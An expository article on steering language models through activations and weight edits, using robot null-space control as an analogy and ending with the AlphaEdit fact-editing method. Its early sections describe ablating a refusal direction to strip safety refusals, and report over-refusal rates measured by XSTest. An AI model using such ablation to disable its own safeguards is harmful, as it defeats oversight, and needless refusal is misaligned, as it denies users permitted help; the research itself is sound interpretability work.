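# Changing one behaviour of a language model through its activations while leaving its other abilities intact

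## How activations are changed, and how damage is measured

A language model reads text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, using two kinds of numbers. Its weights, often many billions of them, are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations exist only while the model runs and depend on the text it is given. Activation steering alters a model's behaviour by changing these activations as the model runs. For example, adding a single fixed vector at one layer can make a model refuse a harmless request, and subtracting it can make the model answer a harmful one. A related technique, model editing, changes some of the weights instead.

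Both take far less compute than retraining, but a change meant for one behaviour (the target behaviour) easily causes unwanted changes in others (side effects). This happens because the numbers that lead to a refusal, for example, are in the same vectors as the numbers for topic, grammar and facts. Engineers face a similar problem with robots that have spare joints, and they solve it by letting the robot do a second task only through motions that don't disturb the first. How much of that solution carries over to language models depends on what one changes in the model and on what counts as leaving its other behaviours intact.

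### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately.

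Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Below, "activation" means the vector that a layer holds for one token. Most steering methods act on the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

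Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at layer 10 is still there at layers 11 and 12 unless a later layer cancels it. This is why a single change in the middle of the model can alter a whole answer, and why its effects are hard to contain. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the stream at the midpoint of a 50-layer model has about a hundred times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and as many again after it. With so many neurons sharing so few dimensions, there is little reason to expect each behaviour to have its own direction.

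### Adding, removing, editing

To obtain a steering vector, one collects prompts that bring out the target behaviour and prompts that do not, runs the model on both, and subtracts one average activation from the other. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, give the standard form, which reads as follows for a single layer:

v = average(h, behaviour present) − average(h, behaviour absent)

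h' = h + a·v

Here h is the activation and a is the steering strength. A negative a steers the model away from the behaviour. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of prompts have in common and leaves what distinguishes them. This includes accidental differences in how the prompts were collected, so the choice of prompts matters a good deal.

The best-known case is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and for each token that follows the instruction in the chat format. They kept the vector whose removal best suppressed refusal, choosing only among those that caused refusal when added and barely changed the model's response to harmless prompts when removed. They found such a refusal direction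 in all 13 open chat models they studied. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect, and concede that it might equally represent "harm" or "danger".

Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. Scale v to length one and call the result d. The dot product h·d measures how far the activation extends along d, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

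h' = h − (h·d)d

In two dimensions, let d point along (1, 1) and let h be (5, 1). The part of h along d is (3, 3), so ablation gives h' = (2, −2). Ablation would not change an activation that was already (2, −2), because it has no part along d. Addition moves every activation by the same a·v, whether or not the behaviour was present.

Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal both by ablating the refusal direction and by subtracting its vector. They then computed the loss, the average of −log(probability) over the actual tokens, on harmless text that the unmodified model had written. For Llama-3 8B, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. They explain that activations on harmless inputs already contain little of the refusal direction, so subtracting the full vector pushes them outside the range the model normally produces. Ablation isn't guaranteed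 to be safe either. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, a 2024 paper, points out that setting the component along d to zero may not give a meaningful result, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense when this was done to it.

A weight edit acts one step earlier. A weight matrix W turns an input t into an output Wt, and the edit replaces W with W + D, which changes the output by Dt. Ablating the output of a matrix is an edit of this kind, as a line of algebra shows (dᵀ is d written as a row):

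Wt − d(dᵀWt) = (W − d dᵀW)t, so D = −d(dᵀW)

Because dᵀW is a single row and d is a single column, every column of D is a multiple of d. D therefore has rank one and can change outputs only along d. To reproduce ablation throughout a model, Arditi and colleagues make this edit to every matrix that adds to the residual stream, and to the constant terms, or biases. No contribution then has a component along d, so neither does their sum. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) extends the method to GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model with several alternative MLPs in each layer, by editing each expert's matrix separately. Adding a fixed vector to the activations is also equivalent to changing a bias, so steering and editing are more alike than their names suggest. The practical difference is that one can switch steering off between prompts or set its strength for each.

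### Null spaces and projectors

The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it sends to zero. For example, the matrix with the single row (1, 1) adds the two entries of a vector, so it sends (5, 1) to 6 and (2, −2) to 0. Its null space is the line of all vectors of the form (t, −t).

A projector keeps the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace and removes the rest. The projector onto the line spanned by (1, −1) has the rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). It sends (5, 1) to (2, −2), and applying it again leaves (2, −2) unchanged. This is the ablation from the earlier example. In general, ablating a unit vector d means multiplying by the projector I − d dᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and the result always lies in the null space of dᵀ.

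The same idea can be used to protect behaviour instead of removing it. If an edit adds D to a weight matrix W, the new output for an input x is (W + D)x = Wx + Dx, so the output stays the same exactly when x lies in the null space of D. If the whole protected set (the inputs, facts or abilities that should stay as they are) lies there, it is unaffected however much D changes the outputs for other inputs. This guarantee is exact only on the null space itself. If D has the single row (1, 1), the output for (2, −2) is unchanged, while the output for (2.1, −2) changes by 0.1. The protection therefore depends on whether the protected inputs actually lie in the null space, as the calculation assumed.

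Language researchers first used null spaces to remove information from word vectors, mostly out of concern for fairness. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to detect gender bias in word vectors, projected the vectors onto the classifier's null space, trained a new classifier on the result, and repeated this for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network trained on the same cleaned vectors still reached 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection, computed from the class averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds had.

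In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all the classes have the same average vector. Removing the differences between these averages is therefore enough to stop linear predictors from beating a constant guess. They also derived the erasure that moves the vectors least on average. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, projects out the differences between class averages, and then undoes the rescaling. Gaintseva and colleagues have since proved that plain ablation is the special case in which the activations have zero mean and already vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations may not meet these conditions, and when they don't, plain ablation moves them further than necessary.

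These results guarantee only that linear attackers cannot recover the erased concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses least-squares concept erasure as its main method, but includes nonlinear attackers in its tests because they may recover the concept. Language models are also nonlinear, so a proof about the activations at one layer does not establish what the model will write.

### What "intact" can mean

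The strictest sense of "intact" is that the output probabilities stay the same wherever the target behaviour is not at issue. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

KL = Σ p·log(p/q)

The KL divergence is a sum over the vocabulary and is zero only if the two distributions agree. Arditi and colleagues rejected any candidate direction whose ablation produced an average KL of 0.1 or more on 32 harmless prompts, measured at the first token of the answer.

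It is hard to say whether a KL of 0.1 is small or large, because KL does not translate directly into changed decisions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 copies altered by compression or random noise, and measured how often the most probable next token changed. This share closely followed total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities. The median ratio of the two was 1.05. The share was related to KL only through KL's square root and a factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. A steering vector pushes every token the same way, so the ratio may not hold for steering, but comparing KL values across models still seems likely to mislead.

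Fluency is a looser standard and can be measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss on a sample of text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model can have low perplexity on text it didn't write and still give incoherent long answers, so researchers also have people or a second model rate the coherence of its writing. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures side effects on 67 behaviours, only at steering strengths below those that produce degenerate text.

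Knowledge and skill have standard tests, and the same few recur throughout the literature on steering.

| What should survive | Test | Task and score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | Questions from many academic subjects, four options each; share correct |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | School-level word problems that take several steps; share of final numbers correct |
| Mathematics | MATH | Competition problems; share of final answers correct |
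| Instruction following | AlpacaEval | Open-ended instructions; how often a judge model prefers the answer to a reference model's |
| Instruction following | MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions; average grade from a judge model |
| Willingness to answer | XSTest | 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones; share refused |

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures false refusal, the side effect one would most expect from a method that strengthens refusal. It has 25 safe prompts for each of ten ways a prompt can misleadingly look unsafe, such as words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and violent verbs with innocent objects (killing a Python process). A model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on these, so the test adds 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused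 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues judged every response by hand. Arditi and colleagues instead searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This is quick but counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal, so they added a second, automatic check for harmful content.

### What averages leave out

Most of these tests produce an average score, and steering often looks harmless by that measure. When Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama-3 70B, its score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K. Averages this close can still hide damage to the model's knowledge or arithmetic.

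A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an intervention makes 50 of those answers wrong and corrects 50 others. The score stays at 60%, although 100 answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in models compressed by storing their numbers with fewer bits. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy moved by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

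Compression repairs nearly as many answers as it spoils, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to close calls between options. When a model is wrong, its first choice tends to have only a small lead over its second, so a slight disturbance is enough to change it. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones. With four options, an incorrect answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming correct. Perplexity can mislead in the same way, because gains in probability on some tokens offset losses on others. On MT-Bench, where the models had to write at length, the compressed models with many switched answers did clearly worse than the originals. These experiments tested compression, but gains and losses can offset each other in the same way after any intervention.

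Changes on different tests can also cancel out when averaged. If steering raises one score by ten points and lowers another by ten, the mean change is zero. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by squaring each change, averaging the squares and taking the square root of the average, which gives ten in this example. By this measure, reasoning changed by less than 2% in all the paper's experiments. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgements changed most, by more than 10% in the worst case on Llama-3.1-8B.

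The choice of tests matters at least as much as how their scores are averaged. When Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from 13 models, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in all of them, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. They point out that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what a model might refuse, which makes them the first place to look for damage from removing refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found a larger difference between tests. Steering typically changed scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than 5%, but attempts to talk the same models out of their refusals succeeded more often.

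## A robot arm that does a second task without disturbing the first

A robot arm uses the same joints for several tasks, much as a language model uses the same activations for several behaviours. For the arm, however, an engineer can write down how each joint affects each task. Since 1981 roboticists have used this knowledge to rank tasks, so that the arm carries out the first in full and the second only as far as it can without disturbing the first.

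### Spare joints and the Jacobian

If you rest a hand flat on a table, you can still swing your elbow up and down without moving the hand, because your arm has more ways to move than it needs to place the hand. In his lecture slides *Robots with kinematic redundancy*, De Luca calls a robot redundant for a task if it has more degrees of freedom (for most arms, joints) than the task has dimensions. An arm with three joints that moves in a plane is redundant for putting its hand at a point, which takes two numbers, but not if the task also sets the hand's angle, which takes a third. A six-joint welding robot is redundant because rolling the gun about its own axis doesn't change the weld, so the task has only five dimensions.

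The Jacobian J is the matrix that turns joint velocities into task velocities:

x = Jq

Here q lists the joint velocities and x lists the task velocities (textbooks put a dot over each letter). J has one row for each dimension of the task and one column for each joint, and its entries usually depend on the arm's pose. Suppose a rod of length 1 turns on a single joint. At angle θ above horizontal, the tip is at height sin θ, so the Jacobian for height is cos θ. Turning the joint at speed 1 lifts the tip at speed 1 when the rod is horizontal, but doesn't lift it at all when the rod points straight up.

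To control the arm one has to go the other way, from the x one wants to a suitable q. With spare joints there are infinitely many, and the pseudoinverse J⁺ picks the one with the smallest sum of squared joint velocities. As long as no row of J is a combination of the others,

J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ and q = J⁺x

For J = [1 1 0] and x = 1, this gives q = (½, ½, 0), so the first two joints each contribute half of the motion and the third stays still. The matrix N = I − J⁺J is the projector onto the null space of J, since JN = J − JJ⁺J = 0. For an arm, this null space contains the motions that don't affect the task, such as swinging the elbow while the hand rests on the table.

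### The two-task law

Suppose a flat arm has three joints, and each joint velocity measures how fast a link turns relative to the one before it. The first task is to turn the second link at speed 1 relative to the room. The velocities of joints one and two add up, so J₁ = [1 1 0]. The second task is to turn the third link at speed 1 relative to the first link, so J₂ = [0 1 1], and both tasks use the middle joint.

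Solving each task separately and adding the solutions overshoots both tasks. The separate solutions are (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½), which sum to (½, 1, ½). This gives 1.5 on each task instead of 1, because each solution also moves the other task by a half.

Projection corrects the first task but not the second. Multiplying the second solution by N₁ = I − J₁⁺J₁ turns it into (−¼, ¼, ½), which has no effect on the first task. The total is now (¼, ¾, ½), which gives exactly 1 for the first task and 1.25 for the second. The second task is off because its command didn't account for the motion the first task had already caused or for what the projector would remove.

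The task-priority law corrects for both. Girgin and Calinon (2019), in *Nullspace Structure in Model Predictive Control*, credit it to a 1981 paper by Hanafusa, Yoshikawa and Nakamura and derive it in three steps. Every joint velocity that fulfils the first task has the form

q = J₁⁺x₁ + N₁y

where y can be any vector, since N₁ removes whatever would disturb the first task. The second task requires J₂q = x₂. Inserting q and moving the known part to the right gives

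J₂N₁y = x₂ − J₂J₁⁺x₁

The right-hand side is what remains of the second task once the first has had its effect. Solving for y with a pseudoinverse and putting the result back gives

q = J₁⁺x₁ + (J₂N₁)⁺(x₂ − J₂J₁⁺x₁)

The second term no longer needs a factor N₁ in front of it, because the output of (J₂N₁)⁺ already lies in the null space of J₁.

In the example, J₂N₁ = (−½, ½, 1) and its pseudoinverse is (−⅓, ⅓, ⅔). The first task already moves the second by ½, which leaves ½ to do. The law therefore gives

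q = (½, ½, 0) + ½ · (−⅓, ⅓, ⅔) = (⅓, ⅔, ⅓)

and both tasks come out at exactly 1.

### Longer lists of tasks

Siciliano and Slotine (1991), in *A general framework for managing multiple tasks in highly redundant robotic systems*, extended the law to any number of ranked tasks. Start with q₀ = 0 and P₀ = I, and for each task k in order of priority compute

qₖ = qₖ₋₁ + (JₖPₖ₋₁)⁺(xₖ − Jₖqₖ₋₁)

Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ − (JₖPₖ₋₁)⁺(JₖPₖ₋₁)

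The first line corrects the current solution for the remaining error in task k, using only motions that the earlier tasks leave free. The second line, which De Luca credits to Baerlocher and Boulic (1998), updates the set of free motions by removing the directions that task k uses.

With two tasks in place, the example arm has one free direction left, (1, −1, 1). If the third task is to keep the first joint still, then J₃ = [1 0 0] and x₃ = 0. The first joint currently turns at ⅓, so the recursion subtracts a third of the free direction. The result is (0, 1, 0), which fulfils all three tasks. A fourth task would have no effect, because P₃ is zero. *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach* (Patil, Funada and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, if the tasks don't conflict, adding them is useful only until their dimensions sum to the number of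 degrees of freedom.

Multiplying the separate projectors of the earlier tasks takes less computation than finding one joint projector for all of them, but it protects only the first task and not necessarily those in between. Suppose a third command is to turn only the first joint, (1, 0, 0). Applying N₂ and then N₁ gives (½, −½, 0), which leaves the first task alone but changes the second by −½. The joint projector P₂ gives (⅓, −⅓, ⅓), which changes neither. Protecting several things at once therefore requires a projector computed from all of them together.

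### Tasks that almost conflict

Suppose the second task depends on the joints in nearly the same way as the first, with J₂ = [1 1 0.01], and let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The first two joints must add up to 1 for the first task, which pushes the second task to 1 as well. Only the third joint can bring the second task back to 0, and it has a hundredth of the effect of either other joint, so the law gives q = (½, ½, −100).

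The arm can easily do either task alone, and its pose isn't awkward for either. The problem arises only when the tasks are combined, and roboticists call it an algorithmic singularity. A near conflict is more dangerous than an exact one. If J₂ were exactly [1 1 0], then J₂N₁ and its pseudoinverse would be zero, and the arm would do the first task and ignore the second. If the third joint instead has an effect of 0.01, the second task becomes possible, but only at a speed that could wreck the robot.

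The usual remedy is damped least squares. Instead of insisting on x = Jq, it minimises

½‖x − Jq‖² + ½μ²‖q‖²

so it accepts some error in the task in return for slower joints. The solution replaces J⁺ by Jᵀ(JJᵀ + μ²I)⁻¹. Suppose joint motion of speed 1 in the best direction moves the task at speed σ. The pseudoinverse then needs a joint speed of 1/σ for each unit of task speed, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. The damped version uses σ/(σ² + μ²), which never exceeds 1/(2μ).

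In the example σ is 0.01. With μ = 0.01, the third joint turns at −50 and the second task's value is 0.5 instead of 0. With μ = 0.1, the joint turns at only −0.99, but the second task's value is 0.99, almost the same as if the second task had not been requested. The first task's value stays at exactly 1 in both cases.

The trade-off between joint speed and accuracy can be much more favourable. De Luca gives the example of a two-joint arm that is almost fully stretched, with a desired hand velocity of length 1. The exact solution has a joint-velocity vector of length 1.41. With μ² = 0.001, this length drops to 0.48, and the error in the hand's velocity is only 0.014. With μ² = 10, it drops to 0.15, but the error rises to 0.67, about two-thirds of the desired velocity.

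The first task stayed exact above because only the second term of the law was damped. Engineers use damping to keep the calculation stable, but if they also damp the pseudoinverse inside N₁, the projector no longer removes everything it should. Girgin and Calinon show that this adds an error term of μ²/(σ² + μ²) to the projector in each direction it should block. For J₁ = [1 1 0], where σ² = 2, a damping of μ² = 0.01 lets about 0.5% of the second command's effect on the first task leak through.

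Damping limits joint speeds only indirectly, but De Luca also describes a method that enforces the limits directly. It fixes the joint that most exceeds its limit at that limit and has the other joints make up the difference. If they can't, it slows the task's motion without changing its direction. Suppose the first task alone requires joint speeds of (½, ½, 0), and joint one can turn at no more than 0.3. Joint two then has to turn at 0.7. If its own limit is 0.6, the arm does the task at 0.9 of the requested speed.

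### Safety constraints that switch on and off

Every task so far has been active all the time, but many safety constraints are needed only some of the time. For example, the constraint that keeps a robot's left hand clear of its right hand matters only when the hands are close. Keeping it always active blocks safe motions, while switching it on only when needed changes the projector abruptly.

Dietrich and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked on this problem with Justin, a humanoid robot with 51 driven joints. Their 2012 paper, *Integration of Reactive, Torque-Based Self-Collision Avoidance Into a Task Hierarchy*, puts collision avoidance at the top of the ranking. It acts like a spring that pushes two body parts apart once they come within a set distance. For one such constraint, with J scaled to length one, the projector for the lower-ranked torques is

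N = I − a·JᵀJ

where a is 0 when the constraint is off and 1 when it is on. Say a lower-ranked task is pushing the right hand towards the left one. At a = 0 all of that push gets through, and at a = 1 none does. Justin's controller runs in a cycle of 1 ms, so with a plain switch the push would vanish within a millisecond. In a simulated arm with three joints, the commanded torques jumped each time the constraint switched on or off. On a real robot such commands make the motion unstable.

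They solve this by letting *a* rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as the distance shrinks. In one experiment, the transition began when Justin's hands were 13 cm apart and ended at 5 cm. At the hand's top commanded speed of 0.6 m/s, the steepest part of this curve removes about 1% of the push per cycle. The right hand swerved around the left and reached its goal. In another experiment, they commanded the right hand to a point inside the left one. The right hand stopped short and stayed there, as the ranking requires.

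Because the transition is smooth, the protection is complete only at its end. Between 13 and 5 cm, the lower-ranked task can still push part of the way towards a collision. Dietrich and colleagues also used multiplied projectors, which need less computation, because the controller has to run in real time. They concede that this scheme doesn't strictly keep the order of priority.

### Which metric, and whether to project at all

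The pseudoinverse minimises the sum of squared joint velocities, which treats all joints alike. One can instead minimise qᵀWq, where W is a matrix that makes some joints more costly to move than others:

J_W⁺ = W⁻¹Jᵀ(JW⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹

If the first joint has a weight of 4 and the others 1, the joint velocities for the first task in the example become (0.2, 0.8, 0) instead of (½, ½, 0). The arm still performs the task, and I − J_W⁺J still blocks every joint velocity that would disturb it. The metric W only determines which of the harmless motions the arm makes. Rescaling word vectors before projecting them, as one erasure method does, is the same kind of choice.

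For robots that receive torques as commands, the metric matters more, at least in theory. A torque that has no effect on a stationary hand can still accelerate it through the arm's inertia. Using the inertia matrix as W prevents this. Dietrich, Ott and Albu-Schäffer (2015) showed in *An Overview of Null Space Projections for Redundant, Torque Controlled Robots* that infinitely many other matrices do too. The same three researchers proved in *Multi-Objective Compliance Control of Redundant Manipulators* that, with the inertia matrix as metric, a robot left undisturbed settles into its tasks in order of priority, for any number of levels. The proof assumes that no Jacobian loses rank, which excludes the singularities described above.

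The choice of metric hardly mattered on a real arm. In *Exploiting Redundancy to Facilitate Physical Interaction*, Hermus, Lachner and colleagues (2021) had a seven-joint arm move its hand around a circle of 10 cm radius while a second task pulled the joints towards a fixed posture that always conflicted with the circle. They compared four metrics, including the inertia matrix, and the results differed by less than 1.5 mm in position and less than 1 newton in force. The inertia matrix had no advantage even in fast motion, and was often slightly worse than the plain pseudoinverse.

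Hermus and colleagues also tested simple addition, without a projector. Addition pulled the hand far off the circle when the first task fixed both the hand's position and its orientation, which left the arm one spare dimension. It did about as well as projection when the first task fixed only the position, leaving four spare dimensions. A simulated three-joint arm with no friction and a perfect model also had a much smaller error once it had a spare dimension, so the effect isn't limited to one machine. They suspect that with more poses available, the arm is more likely to settle into one where the tasks barely conflict.

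The extra dimensions came from no longer controlling the hand's orientation, so the first task protected less than before. Still, the result shows that a harmless second task is not enough evidence that projection helped. Plain addition might have been harmless too, and only a direct comparison can show whether it was.

In these experiments, the hand still deviated measurably from its path under projection, which in theory removes all conflict between the tasks. The projector depends on a model of the arm's geometry, and if the model is slightly wrong, so is the null space. Hermus and colleagues think projection may be more sensitive to such errors than addition is.

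### A ranking that holds only from moment to moment

The law finds the best joint velocity for the present pose but ignores where the motion leads. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mobile robot whose first task is to avoid obstacles and whose second is to reach a goal. Between the robot and the goal is a U-shaped obstacle with its open side facing the robot. The robot drives into the U and gets stuck at the far wall, where the first task cancels all further progress, although there is a clear way around. The robot never completes the second task, even though the two tasks are ranked correctly throughout.

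A protected task can go wrong over time if it leaves something out. In a demonstration that De Luca describes, a seven-joint arm repeatedly traced the same closed path with its hand, near a person. The task specified only the hand's position. The hand came back to its starting point after each round, but the joints did not, because the pseudoinverse doesn't return them to their earlier angles. The arm's posture drifted, and in the third round one of its links hit something.

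Patil and colleagues address the first problem by adding a planner. It simulates many random trajectories for the hardest task and weights them by how well they turn out, while simple controllers handle the other tasks. The projectors still enforce the ranking of tasks at each step. Planning ahead can get the robot out of the U, but it takes much more computation.

Small errors also build up because the Jacobian is only a linear approximation. If the rod from the first example turns by 0.1 radians from the horizontal, the Jacobian predicts a rise of 0.1, and the true rise is 0.0998. Over many steps such differences accumulate. De Luca therefore replaces the desired task velocity with

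x + K·(desired position − measured position)

where K is a positive gain. If K is 5 per second and the hand is 2 cm away from where it should be, the controller adds 10 cm per second in the direction of the correct position. Without this feedback the arm would follow the right velocity from the wrong place.

### Carrying the law over to language models

For a language model, let q be the change made to an activation or to the weights. The first task is to keep the model's outputs the same on the protected set, and the second is to bring about the target behaviour. Since the first task asks for no change, x₁ is zero and the law becomes shorter:

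q = (J₂N₁)⁺x₂

| Robot arm | Language model |
|---|---|
| Joint velocities q | Change to an activation or to the weights |
| First task, J₁ | Outputs on the protected set, which should not change |
| Second task, J₂ | Target behaviour |
| Projector N₁ | Projector that removes the part of the change affecting the protected set |
| Algorithmic singularity | Target behaviour and protected abilities depend on nearly the same directions |
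| Constraint that is active part of the time | Gate |

Protecting the first task makes the change needed for the second task larger. With J₁ = [1 1 0] and J₂ = [0 1 1], the shortest change that moves the second task by 1 is (0, ½, ½), which has length 0.71. If the first task must not move, the shortest change is (−⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which has length 0.82. If J₂ is instead [1 1 0.01], the shortest change that protects the first task is (0, 0, 100). A change that large would push an activation far outside the range the model normally produces, so a limit on steering strength has the same purpose and drawback as damping.

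With this order of priorities, the target behaviour is lost when it conflicts with general ability. If refusing a harmful chemistry question and answering a harmless one depend on the same directions, the model keeps answering both. Justin's designers ranked safety first, whereas a method that protects general ability and adds refusal only in the remaining directions ranks safety second. That may be the right choice for a product.

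The researchers who brought null spaces into language models mostly took the algebra from continual learning rather than robotics. Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on new tasks without erasing old ones. AlphaEdit, a method for rewriting facts in a model's weights, cites a 2021 paper from that field for its projection step. In this setting, the first task is a collection of recorded inputs, and the projector blocks changes that would affect the network's responses to them. The matrices are much the same as in robotics, but the guarantee that a robot's second task won't disturb its first also depends on conditions that a language model may not meet.

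The first condition is a known map from command to outcome. A robot's Jacobian can be calculated from the lengths of its links. In a language model, a weight edit has an exactly linear effect only up to the output of the edited matrix. One can compute a Jacobian through the nonlinear layers that follow, but it holds only for one text and small changes, and steering vectors are often large.

There must also be enough spare dimensions. A varied protected set can fill every dimension of an activation, even one with thousands of entries, just as three tasks used up the three joints in the example. The exact null space is then empty except for the zero vector, so one has to treat directions in which the protected inputs have only small components as if they were empty. Those small components cause leakage.

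A robot also recomputes its Jacobian and projector as it moves, up to a thousand times a second, and uses feedback to correct the remaining errors. A steering vector, by contrast, usually stays the same for every token. Normally, nobody measures whether the model's arithmetic or knowledge is still intact while it is writing an answer, so feedback can't be used to correct any damage.

Finally, the list of tasks has to be complete. The arm that drifted into a collision was following its hand path, but its list didn't include keeping its other links clear. Similarly, steering can leave MMLU scores almost unchanged but make a model easier to talk out of its refusals. A projector computed from general-knowledge text won't necessarily protect refusals, and adding them to the protected set leaves fewer directions available for steering.

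## AlphaEdit: rewriting facts in the weights while protecting the rest

AlphaEdit applies the robot's two-task law, almost unchanged, to the weights of a language model. The first task is to preserve the model's outputs for a large sample of facts, and the second is to replace other facts that the model has learned. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proved in *AlphaEdit* that the edits don't change the outputs for this sample if a suitable null space exists. Real models usually have no such null space, and much of the later research on the method is about what happens in that case.

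### A layer as a store of facts

The MLP in each layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn the activation into a longer vector, the key k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, keys have 6,400 entries and values have 1,600. Researchers who edit facts treat W as a store that returns a value for each key. For example, the key might encode the question of where the latest Olympic Games took place, and the value might encode Paris.

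Changing a fact requires its key and a new value. The key comes from the last token of the subject. Fang and colleagues find the new value by adjusting v with gradient descent, in 25 steps for Llama 3 8B, to make the new answer as probable as possible. The edit must then change W so that it returns the new value for the same key.

The choice of which layers to edit goes back to a 2022 experiment in which researchers added noise to a model's activations, restored them at different layers, and checked where this brought back the right answer. Fang and colleagues follow this approach and edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) object in *LOKI* that the experiment restored ten neighbouring layers at a time but credited only the middle one. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that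 although such methods write to these layers, the model does not necessarily store the fact there.

### Weighing new facts against old ones

AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT, a 2023 method for inserting many facts at once. MEMIT stacks the keys of the new facts as columns of a matrix K₁ and their desired values as columns of V₁. A third matrix, K₀, holds the keys of facts to protect, usually from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The edit D is the one that minimises

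‖(W + D)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖DK₀‖²

The first term measures how far the new facts are from their desired values, and the second measures how much the edit changes the old ones. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the change that the new facts need, the solution is

D = RK₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose each key has two entries and each value has one. The protected keys are (2, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the output for the new key (1, 1) should rise by 1. With λ = 1, the best D is (0.002, 0.988). It raises the new key's output by 0.99 and changes the two protected outputs by 0.005 and 0.099. A larger λ protects the old facts better but weakens the edit. Fang and colleagues argue that earlier methods favoured the new facts over the old ones, so damage to the old facts built up from edit to edit.

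### Projecting the edit

AlphaEdit avoids the compromise by allowing only edits that have no effect on the protected keys. It starts from the same K₀ and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. For an eigenvector u of length one, the eigenvalue is

uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖²

This is the sum of the squared components of all protected keys along u. If it is zero, no protected key has any part in that direction. Let U contain the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as its columns. Then P = UUᵀ is the projector onto the directions that the protected keys leave empty, so PK₀ = 0. If the edit has the form DP,

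(W + DP)K₀ = WK₀ + DPK₀ = WK₀

and the protected values stay the same. Working with K₀K₀ᵀ instead of K₀ also keeps the calculation manageable, because the matrix has 6,400 columns in GPT-2 XL instead of 100,000.

Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep all directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01. The released code uses 0.02, according to Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*. With the old facts supposedly safe, their term drops out, and AlphaEdit minimises

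‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖DP‖² + ‖DPKₚ‖²

The second term limits the size of the edit. The third protects the facts from earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ. For a single new fact with key k and no earlier edits, the solution is

DP = R(Pk)ᵀ / (‖Pk‖² + 1)

This has the same form as the robot's damped solution, with the projected key in place of J₂N₁ and 1 in place of μ². AlphaSteer later applied the same kind of projector to activations.

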